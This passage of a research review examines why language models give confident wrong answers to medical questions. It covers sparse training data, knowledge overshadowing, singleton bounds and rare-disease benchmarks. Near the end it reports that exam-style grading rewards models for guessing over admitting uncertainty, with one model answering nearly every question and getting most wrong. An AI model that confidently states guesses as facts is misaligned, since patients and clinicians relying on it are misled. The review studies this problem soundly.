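The follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), classifies errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. The table names the four combinations and gives invented examples. The examples all use the question of which enzyme patients lack in Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder that weakens the muscles. The right answer is acid alpha-glucosidase. Glucocerebrosidase is the enzyme involved in Gaucher disease, a related disorder.

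| | High certainty | Low certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The model has the knowledge** | *Certainty misalignment.* It names the right enzyme when asked plainly, but says "glucocerebrosidase" in ten of ten samples when the question follows a worried parent's message. | *Hesitation.* It names the right enzyme when asked plainly, but after the parent's message its samples are split between glucocerebrosidase and several other enzymes. |
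| **The model lacks the knowledge** | *Uninformed guess.* It never names the right enzyme, however the question is worded, and says "glucocerebrosidase" in ten of ten samples. | *Informed hedging.* It never names the right enzyme, and its samples name a different wrong one nearly every time. |

If sparse medical knowledge leads to confident errors, those errors belong in the "uninformed guess" cell. *HACK* suggests that a model could end up there by memorising false information or by making up something plausible.

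The knowledge test again used six answers to a plain question. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B got none of the six right on about 30% of TriviaQA questions and about 62% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They got all six right on almost all the other questions, and one to five right on at most about 5%.

Six failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact, so the researchers checked the classification by steering. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between right and wrong answers, and added it to the model's activity as it answered. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions that the models had shown they could answer, and 5–7% on the others. The two groups evidently differ, although the models may have had some of the supposedly missing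 knowledge.

The researchers also replaced the rather contrived introductions with 56 everyday ones, such as requests for help. Errors still appeared, and 9–43% of them were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, question set and measure. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

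*HACK* measures certainty only for questions that the models could answer, so it gives no figures for the lower row of the table, where the model lacks the knowledge and most of the errors fall. On TriviaQA, Mistral never gave a correct answer to 31.8% of the questions. It knew the answers to 64.6%, and with the everyday introductions it got 4.9% of those wrong, or 3.2% of the whole set. Errors on questions it didn't know therefore outnumbered errors on questions it knew by about ten to one. On Natural Questions, the ratio was more than twenty to one.

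*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* both deliberately exclude cases where the model might not know the answer, because its certainty could then simply reflect a false belief. This strengthens their evidence that confident errors exist, but it also means the evidence can't show that sparse knowledge causes them. If anything, it shows that a model can be confidently wrong without a gap in its knowledge. Tan and colleagues counted errors of every origin but didn't investigate the causes.

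### Guesses without the knowledge

To measure how often uninformed guesses occur, researchers would need to find questions that a model can't answer correctly however they are worded, and then measure the entropy of its answers. Several studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings, varying the instructions and sampling settings. They then grouped the questions that a model had originally got wrong according to its answers in the other attempts.

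| Result over all attempts | Only an answer allowed | "I don't know" also allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, expressed doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right, never expressed doubt | 36% | 4% |

Apparent uninformed guesses fell from 36% to 4% when an instruction allowed the models to say they didn't know. That drop overstates how readily the models expressed doubt, because one expression of doubt in any attempt was enough to move a question out of the bottom row.

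Kim, Gal and colleagues count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, which is different from low entropy. If a model names a different wrong person each time without hedging, its errors belong in the bottom row even though its entropy is high. They call these errors confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use the word differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues also ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, which on average missed 34% of the errors in the bottom row when the models had to answer, and 50% of the few that remained when the models could also say "I don't know".

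Their test for knowledge is much more lenient than requiring six right answers out of six. Of the questions that a model got right at least once, Gemma answered the typical one correctly in only 17% of wordings, and Llama in 13%. A model choosing between a few plausible candidates could do that well by luck, so the 62% probably includes some questions whose answers the model didn't know.

Mason and Anand tested small models on unanswerable questions and found that entropy usually rose when the models had no relevant knowledge. They also suggest that entropy may be high when a model correctly recalls an obscure fact, because it is drawing specific details from less common training text. If so, correct answers that rely on rare knowledge would often have high entropy, and a filter that accepts only low-entropy answers would tend to reject them.

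*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that complete ignorance is easier to detect than partial knowledge. The study separates errors that draw on learned associations about the subject from errors that don't. In the models' internal activity, errors without such associations formed distinct clusters that a detector could pick out, while errors that drew on them largely overlapped with true answers. So in the Pompe example, errors may be harder to detect if the model has learned that the disease involves a missing enzyme, but not which one, than if it has learned nothing about the disease.

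The evidence on larger and newer models is less direct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 choose between two candidate answers, and separately tested them on the two facts that settle the choice. Models chose wrongly 38–47% of the time when they lacked only the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and 32–39% of the time when they lacked only the fact that confirms the right one. Their stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers, but it often remained high, and in one setting DeepSeek's average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for entropy, so these results don't show how concentrated the models' probabilities were.

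*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. No model combined broad coverage with few hallucinations, and those that hallucinated less also withheld answers that would have been right. The paper conjectures that models can't distinguish their hallucinations from their knowledge. The trade-off is consistent with confident guessing, but it could also occur if models detected their own ignorance unreliably.

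*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the original explanation because it measures probabilities and also records how well known the subject of each question is. It put 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each pair made up of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. It counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the wrong answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. Such errors made up less than 1% of all answers from the pretrained models and roughly 2–10% of those from the instruction-tuned ones. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493 as real factual errors.

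On PopQA, the confident errors were concentrated among mostly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The correct answer was rarely a close second. When Huang and colleagues read out predictions from the model's internal layers, the correct token ranked first for only about 4% of confident errors and below fiftieth for more than a third. This pattern is consistent with missing knowledge, but they didn't test whether the models could answer reworded versions of the questions.

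About 68% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors recurred in ten further samples. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the pretrained models to 0.51 for the instruction-tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues found a much higher average of 0.79, even though their models included the instruction-tuned LLaMA 2 Chat. The resampling covered only high-probability errors, so the 0.51 may not apply to errors in general.

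The exact figures are unreliable, because the paper's tables give different counts for what appear to be the same models and conflict on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. The direction of the change in confident errors is more credible, because *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also found an increase after instruction tuning, using a different method. Both models in a pair learned from the same pretraining text, so they should have largely the same knowledge gaps, yet the instruction-tuned one made many more confident errors. This suggests that although gaps can explain why answers are wrong, the model's confidence in them depends heavily on later training.

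## Why rarely seen medical facts are recalled badly

Researchers can test whether scarce training text leads to wrong answers by counting the training documents that mention a fact and then asking the model about it. This requires public training text, which most commercial developers don't provide, so the most direct evidence comes from older open models and trivia questions.

### Counting documents

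*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents that contained both a name from a question and a name from its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, the names were Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

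The counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore mean that only three or four documents state the fact. Counting documents by one name alone worked less well, and didn't predict accuracy among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model can evidently train on many documents about Dante without learning where he was born.

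Questions about rare facts might be harder for reasons other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents. But those people were given the relevant background text, so the comparison shows only that the questions weren't confusing.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. So the model does learn these facts from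 the relevant documents, but a model of this size seems to learn very little from only a handful of them.

Models may recall rare facts badly because of how they are trained. Each time a fact appears, training shifts the model's parameters slightly towards predicting it. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected shift is proportional to the fact's frequency and that later updates from more common text can overwrite it. They add that rare names are harder to learn because the tokenizer splits them into many fragments. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters through pretraining and found that the model kept learning and forgetting facts until the end.

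Larger models recall more rare facts. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The estimate assumes the training text and method of 2022, so it is a poor forecast for current models. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that more web text would help much, because largely the same facts were rare in five separately collected bodies of text.

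### The singleton bound

Kandpal and colleagues studied facts that appear a few times in the training text, while Kalai and colleagues prove a result about facts that don't appear at all. Their result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained.

Suppose a training text contains N statements, each of which answers one question, such as which enzyme is missing in a certain disease. A question is a singleton if exactly one statement answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. For example, if six statements name the missing enzyme in Gaucher disease, two name it in Pompe disease, and two other diseases get one statement each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. The rate is a share of statements, so it is 20% even though two of the four questions, or 50%, are singletons.

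The singleton rate estimates how many questions the text leaves unanswered. If question c comes up with probability μ_c, all N statements miss it with probability (1 − μ_c)^N. The expected share of future questions that the text has missed is therefore:

Σ_c μ_c (1 − μ_c)^N

Any one of the N statements could be the only one about c, so the expected number of singletons is Σ_c N μ_c (1 − μ_c)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives the expected singleton rate:

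Σ_c μ_c (1 − μ_c)^(N−1)

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − μ_c, which is very close to 1 for a rare question. In the enzyme example, about 20% of further questions from the same source should concern diseases that the ten statements don't mention. The idea goes back to Alan Turing.

A model can only guess at an answer that its training text lacks. If a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, the guess is wrong 364 times in 365. The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to imitate text that answers such questions. A model that always declined would be miscalibrated. The term δ in the bound measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model gives responses that it rates as more likely than a blind guess and how often those responses appear in the text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small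 because miscalibration raises the penalty.

With |E| as the number of possible wrong answers to each question, the error rate satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million statements about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term rises to 0.90 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in the larger example, so the bound can't be much higher. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the bound, describes an algorithm that comes close to it by memorising every fact in the text and spreading its remaining probability evenly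 over the statements it hasn't seen.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) simulated the relationship between singleton share and hallucination rate using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the singleton share.

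Several assumptions limit what the bound implies for medicine:

- **The text contains no errors.** Real text does, which should make matters worse.
- **Each question has one right answer, and nothing else in the text helps to predict it.** This fits birthdays better than drugs, since a model that has never seen a particular statin can guess from the name that it lowers cholesterol.
- **Users ask questions with the same frequencies as the text answers them.** Doctors may consult a model mainly about the unusual cases.
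- **The model has had no further training.** Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, which otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

The assumption about frequencies makes a large difference. *EHRAdapt* (2026) used health records with 717 million clinical events, such as diagnoses and laboratory tests. These events fall into 78,384 types. At least a tenth of the types occur only once and half occur 20 times or fewer, while the most common occurs about 88 million times. If each event were a statement, the singleton rate would be about 0.002% at most. A model could then make hardly any errors on everyday questions, consistent with the bound, and still do badly on a test that includes every type once.

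Another limitation of the bound is that it explains why a model makes errors, but not why it makes them confidently. A well-calibrated model, with a δ of zero, spreads its guesses about a missing birthday over all 365 dates, which gives a high entropy of 8.5 bits. If it instead put all its probability on one date for each missing birthday, δ would be about as large as the singleton rate and the bound would vanish. Kalai and colleagues separately attribute confident guessing to the way developers grade models.

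### Counts for medical facts

In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) applied the document-counting method to medicine. They took about 100,000 facts from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, and counted the papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, that mention both terms in each fact. In their test set, 81% of the facts had fewer than ten such papers. They then asked six open models a question about each fact, such as "What is Diabetes treated by?"

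Accuracy was lower on facts with fewer papers, but the drop was less steep than in the trivia study. BioMedLM, a model trained on PubMed, was 23% less accurate on facts with fewer than ten papers than on those with at least 1,000. For Llama 2, the drop was 17%. Both figures are relative, so a 23% drop could mean a fall from 40% to 31%.

Much of the drop may come from how the test is marked. Some questions have several right answers, but each test item accepts only one. If the expected answer to "What is hypertension associated with?" is heart disease, a model that answers "stroke" gets no credit. Among the rarest facts, 90.4% had several right answers, a higher proportion than among common facts. For facts with a single right answer, frequency made almost no difference.

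An invented example shows how much the mix of question types could matter. Suppose a model scores 40% on questions with one right answer and 20% on questions with several, whatever their frequency. If 90.4% of the rare questions and half of the common ones have several right answers, the model scores 22% on the rare group and 30% on the common group. That is a relative drop of 27%, even though frequency doesn't affect what the model knows in this example. However, Yi and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with several answers rose with frequency, so the mix of question types is probably not the whole explanation.

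They then inserted the facts directly into BioMedLM. The best method, ROME, changes the parameters in one layer so that the model gives a chosen answer. It worked for about 98% of the facts in every frequency group when the question used the inserted wording. When the question was reworded, it worked for 68% of the rarest facts and 73% of the most common. A small gap remained even though every fact had been inserted in the same way.

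Yi and colleagues also noticed that accuracy varied more for rare facts, and they took this to mean that models are less confident about them. But variation in accuracy doesn't measure confidence. A model could get half of the rare facts wrong while assigning a probability of 0.99 to each wrong answer.

*Fact or Guesswork?* asks models whether a statement is true or false, which avoids the problem of questions with several right answers. Its 3,000 statements come from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines many medical vocabularies. Each true statement has three false counterparts, made by swapping one term for another of the same type. The GPT models averaged 83%, the Claude 3 models 77%, the Llama 3 models 68% and the Qwen2.5 models 59%.

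A program that always answered "false" would score 75% without any medical knowledge. The Llama and Qwen models scored lower than that, and the Claude models only slightly higher. On the true statements alone, the GPT models scored 69% and the Llama models 39%. Some of the failures reflect a tendency to answer "false".

The evidence that rarity lowers accuracy is weak, because it comes from comparing only the five best and five worst types of term, which differ in many other ways. Accuracy was 41% for signs and symptoms and 55% for hormones, but 95% for proteins, and the types with low accuracy tended to contain terms that appear less often in PubMed. Random guessing would score 50%, so missing knowledge alone shouldn't produce 41%. Asterixis, one of the supposedly uncommon terms, is a flapping tremor of the hands that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure.

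The calibration results are mixed too. Several general models were overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. MeLLaMA-13B, which had extra medical training, was fairly well calibrated when its confidence was above 50%. The study doesn't separate these results by how rare the terms are, so it can't show whether overconfidence is worse for rare ones.

### What models know about rare diseases

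In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the main features and causal genes of 10,892 rare diseases. They compared the features each model listed with expert-maintained lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If the experts list 15 features and the model lists ten, two of which match, the index is 2/23, or 0.09. The median index was below 0.10 for all six models.

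The models did much better on genes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a median of 64% of the known causal genes and GPT-4o named 61%, while the open models named 35–50%. All the models also named genes that weren't on the lists. Groza and colleagues suggest that genes are easier because each has one official symbol, whereas doctors describe the same feature in many ways. This variety partly explains the low Jaccard scores, since a feature that is slightly too general counts as a complete miss. The two commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for related terms.

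Groza and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with LIRICAL, a program that ranks diseases by how well they fit a patient's features. They replaced its disease descriptions with the models' own lists and ran it on more than 8,000 patient records. With Claude's lists, the program found the right disease about as often as with those from Orphanet, a major rare-disease database. But when the models had to name the disease themselves, their first ten suggestions usually included the right one in no more than 10% of cases. Counting a correct disease family as a success raised the scores, so strict marking explains some of the failures. The models had still learned useful facts about these diseases that they failed to apply when given a patient, so a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

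*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases. The systems ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases, but results varied so much between studies that this average means little. Some of the variation was associated with the share of ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million.

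| Set of test cases | Ultra-rare diseases | Right disease ranked first, by models without added tools or training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32–46% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16–20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20–24% |

Prevalence alone does not determine accuracy, because scores on RareBench and MAC Medline differ even though their diseases are similarly rare. Nguyen and colleagues note that parts of RareBench contain many patients with the same disease, while each case in MAC Medline is a different disease, taken from a single published report. They could find prevalence figures for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store. They rated every result as having a high risk of bias, usually because the test cases might have been in the models' training text.

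In the meta-analysis, a fine-tuned system called MINT ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of outside cases when its fine-tuning data had included that disease, and in 7.0% when they hadn't. The diseases left out may also have been harder to diagnose, but a gap this large is difficult to explain without some effect of exposure during training.

Published cases are usually tidier than hospital notes. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, 2026) therefore tests models on the records of 145 hospital patients. A language model searched the notes for rare diseases and four medical annotators confirmed them. Leading models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. According to Badhe and colleagues, open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant features. The untidy notes may explain part of this, along with the rarity of the diseases.

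### Better on rare diseases, in teaching cases

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It tested ten models on RadM-Bench, a set of 360 radiology teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Each model suggested five diagnoses for each case. A suggestion earned up to three points for completeness, and those points counted for less if it was lower on the list.

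In the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when they were given only the patient's history. OpenAI's o3, for example, averaged 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones. With images added, all ten did better on the rare diseases. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models know less about diseases that affect fewer people.

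In the hospital cases, seven of the ten models scored higher on common diseases than on rare ones when given only the history. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored 0.62 on rare diseases and 0.43 on common ones in the teaching cases, but 0.32 and 0.56 in the hospital cases. The other three models, GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 4 Scout, still scored slightly higher on rare diseases. With images, five of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases, some by a wide margin (o3 scored 1.15 on rare diseases and 0.76 on common ones).

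Only 31 of the hospital cases were rare diseases, compared with 164 of the teaching cases, so a single rare case that scores 3 instead of 0 changes the hospital average for rare diseases by 0.10. That is more than the difference between o3's scores on rare diseases (0.61) and common ones (0.58), and nearly as much as the difference of 0.12 for Gemini 2 Flash. The hospital results show that the advantage on rare diseases is not dependable, but they are too imprecise to establish a general disadvantage.

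Wu and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. The teaching cases come from Eurorad, a public website with cases dating back to 1999, so the models may have trained on them, although nobody tested for this. Teaching cases also tend to show the classic form of a disease, while hospital patients often have several conditions or borderline findings. The two sets used different official lists to decide which diseases were rare. Language seems a less likely cause, because translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores of all ten models, though the translation may have lost some information.

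Doctors have little reason to publish routine cases of common diseases, so the common-disease cases on a teaching site may be unusual or difficult. If so, part of the apparent advantage on rare diseases comes from comparing them with harder cases of common ones.

### Rare in patients and rare in text

Medical authors write a great deal about some rare diseases, so the number of patients with a disease can be a poor guide to the number of documents about it. For example, Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited tendency to develop many cancers, is rare, but the models in Groza and colleagues' study described it well.

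Groza and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how well the models' descriptions matched the experts'. They conclude that models do not merely reflect how often things appear on the web, but the result doesn't establish this because they measured how many people have each disease, not how many documents discuss it. The study also covered only rare diseases, so it couldn't reveal a difference between rare and common ones. It does show that, among rare diseases, a disease's prevalence is not a useful guide to how well a model describes it.

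Some facts that matter to many patients are also seldom written down. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compared how well sources cover the uses of drugs and their contraindications, the conditions in which a patient should not take them. Coverage was uneven in two collections of medical prose but not in the US Food and Drug Administration's official drug labels. When models answered from memory, their accuracy followed the coverage in prose. This remains a correlation because the models' training text was not available, but it suggests that a model could fail to know a fact about a widely used drug even though a standard document contains it.

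Routine specialist practice may be even harder to learn from text. Badhe and colleagues list diagnostic workflows and other practical know-how as sparsely documented. An experienced specialist may know what order to run tests in, or which abnormal result to ignore, without ever having seen it in print. Benchmarks made from medical databases can't detect when a model lacks this knowledge, because the databases contain only facts that somebody has recorded.

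Exams have a similar limitation, because a high score is possible with little beyond the associations that are common in text. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that chooses a diagnosis by counting how often each option appears in text together with the clues in the question. On diagnosis questions from two medical exam datasets, it was about as accurate as language models trained on the same text. Combining the program with a language model gave better results than either alone, so the models were doing more than counting.

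*Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) compared models trained on equal amounts of textbook-style and clinical text. The clinical text helped considerably with clinical tasks and was competitive on tests of knowledge, whereas the textbook-style text gave only limited gains on clinical tasks. A model's training data can therefore include plenty of text about a disease but lack the kind that would help the model recognise a patient who has it.

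## How a gap in knowledge becomes a confident answer

Sparse training text alone should produce high entropy, because a well-calibrated model that lacks a fact spreads probability over many answers, as in the example of the missing birthdays. Something else must concentrate the probability on one wrong answer. The main possible causes are a more common fact that replaces the missing one, training after pretraining, and a mechanism in some models that is triggered by a familiar name and makes the model answer as if it knew the fact.

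### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type widely used in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. When it continues "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction when the sentence begins with "He". Across the two sentences, it is therefore wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. If "his mind" is ten times as common in that text as "her mind", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.91 in both sentences.

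Current models can use a whole prompt, but they may still give one detail too little weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, study cases where a common fact is the cause. They start from two groups of statements in the training text that share most of their words. The common statements combine the shared words A with a detail B and lead to the answer C. The rarer ones combine A with a different detail, D, and lead to the answer E. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains A and D but the model answers C, because its prediction is roughly what it would be without the detail:

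P(answer | A, D) ≈ P(answer | A)

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives an example from the open model Olmo-7B. When the model was asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones in the model's public training text.

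Real text can state a fact in countless ways, so nobody can measure such ratios exactly. For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, with between 2 and 100 common statements for each rare one. They took the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare prompt and divided it by the rate at which it gave that answer to the common prompt, where it was right. The result, R, is 0 if the model never makes this error and 1 if the distinguishing detail has no effect. It followed a log-linear law:

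R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. With made-up constants of α = 0.3 and P_c = 0.5, and logarithms to base 10, R is 0.3 at a ratio of 5:1, 0.6 at 50:1 and 0.9 at 500:1. At 5,000:1 it would be 1.2, meaning the rare prompt would produce the common answer more often than the common prompt did, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

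The 2024 paper reports rates for individual models in similar experiments. On random strings, R for Llama 2 7B rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1. On ordinary English sentences about the dates of invented events, it rose from 45.7% to 70.5%. The effect is weaker when the words have meaning but still grows with the ratio.

Overshadowing also increases as the shared text gets longer relative to the distinguishing detail. Zhang and colleagues give an example based on Schrödinger's box, a physics thought experiment in which a live cat has an even chance of surviving. When asked a short question about a dead cat in the box, GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding it alive at 0%. When a longer description surrounded the same word "dead", it answered 50%. Their controlled experiments found the same trend. A case history of 400 tokens with a four-token clue would have a length ratio of 100:1,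 the highest they tested.

They also report that larger models overshadow more, which they attribute to larger models compressing text more efficiently. The evidence that overshadowing increases with size is less consistent. In the 2024 tests on random strings, R averaged 77% for the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, 78–79% for the versions with 410 million to 1.4 billion, and 82% for the version with 2.8 billion. The averages of about 90% came from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which differ from Pythia in more than size. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recall more of the rare facts in real text, which should reduce overshadowing. It isn't clear which effect is stronger in today's much larger models.

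Sometimes the model has learned the rarer fact but fails to use it. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the words it had overlooked in the prompt, then boosted the answers that those words made more likely. This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on a set of overshadowed facts from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training. They describe overshadowing as competition between facts and note that a fact can be overshadowed without being rare.

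### Why a rarer disease can give a lower entropy

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models gave the common answer, not the entropy of their predictions, so the link to low entropy is an inference. Legionnaires' disease, a rare lung infection, looks much like flu or ordinary pneumonia, and *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) notes that a doctor would probably treat one of the common conditions first. Suppose that in a model's training text, every patient who has stayed at a hotel with a contaminated water system has Legionnaires' disease, and every other patient with the same symptoms has ordinary pneumonia. If the model ignores the hotel stay, the probability it gives each disease matches that disease's share of these patients.

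| Pneumonia cases per Legionnaires' case in the text | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of Legionnaires' disease | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.44 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

The model becomes more confident in its error as the correct diagnosis becomes rarer in the text. A safety check that accepted any answer with an entropy below 0.5 bits would reject the answer from the model in the first row and accept the answers from the other two. At a ratio of 100:1, eight samples drawn at a temperature of 1 would all give pneumonia as the diagnosis 92% of the time.

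If patients appear in the same proportions as in the text, this model is perfectly calibrated on average. But it assigns pneumonia the same probability, 0.99, for the patient who stayed at the hotel as for the other 100.

Pretraining also rewards learning the clue less when the disease is rarer. Without the clue, the average penalty for predicting the diagnosis, in bits, equals the entropy in the table. Using the clue would reduce that penalty to zero, saving 0.92 bits per case at 2:1 but only 0.08 bits at 100:1.

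Real models will often have learned the clue only partly. Suppose pneumonia starts out 100 times as likely as Legionnaires' disease, and the model multiplies the odds of Legionnaires' disease by ten because of the hotel. Pneumonia is then still ten times as likely, and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. If the model multiplies the odds by 100, the two diagnoses tie and the entropy is 1 bit. If it multiplies them by 10,000, Legionnaires' disease becomes 100 times as likely as pneumonia and the entropy falls back to 0.08 bits. Entropy can therefore reveal a half-learned clue but can't distinguish a clue the model ignores from one it uses well. This may partly explain why ignorance raises entropy in some experiments and not in others.

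### Gaps with no common rival

When a model doesn't know the dose of a seldom-used drug, there may be no single wrong answer that it tends to give. Many numbers are plausible and nothing in the question favours one of them, so its guesses vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when it guessed a birthday. The guesses may still cluster around doses that are much more common than others, such as 10 mg.

The training text can also lack a fact entirely but contain a pattern that points to a wrong answer. Pentostatin, for example, is a leukaemia drug, but its name ends like those of the statins, which lower cholesterol. A model trained on no text about pentostatin might well classify it as a cholesterol drug in every sample.

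Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, used invented biographies to test misleading patterns of this kind. They gave each of 20,000 fictional people six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. A parameter called ρ set how often the surname determined an attribute, and the remaining attributes were chosen at random. They then trained small models similar to GPT-2 on the biographies of half of these people. Some methods of detecting hallucinations, including measures based on entropy, worked well when ρ was zero. When ρ was 0.9, most of these methods failed, as did classifiers trained on the models' internal activity.

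A theoretical result in the same paper explains the contrast using kernel regression, a much simpler learning method, on data with two kinds of region. In the first, a pattern predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 99% of the time, while in the second the label is random. On a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (certainty), a method that generalises well ends up with a confidence of about 0.98 on unseen cases in the first region and about zero in the second. The first region resembles the 100:1 row of the table, where predictions are nearly always right but have equally high confidence on the exceptions, and the second resembles the birthdays. The proof extends to certain very wide neural networks, but these are still quite different from a trained chatbot.

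Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They collected ten answers to each question, took the most frequent one, and calculated how often the names in the question and that answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the ten answers agreed more and the models stated more confidence. In the group where the names appeared together most often, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the open models.

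The method may account for part of this relationship. If a model's ten answers vary widely, the most frequent one is nearly arbitrary and tends to have little connection with the question, so low agreement could cause low overlap rather than result from it. The experiment with invented biographies avoids this problem because the researchers set the strength of the pattern themselves.

### Why exam-style grading rewards one repeated guess

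Overshadowing can arise in pretraining alone, but later training adds other pressures, including right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards models for guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, might give a little.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA and shows how accuracy scores can mislead developers. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who compared only accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses more.

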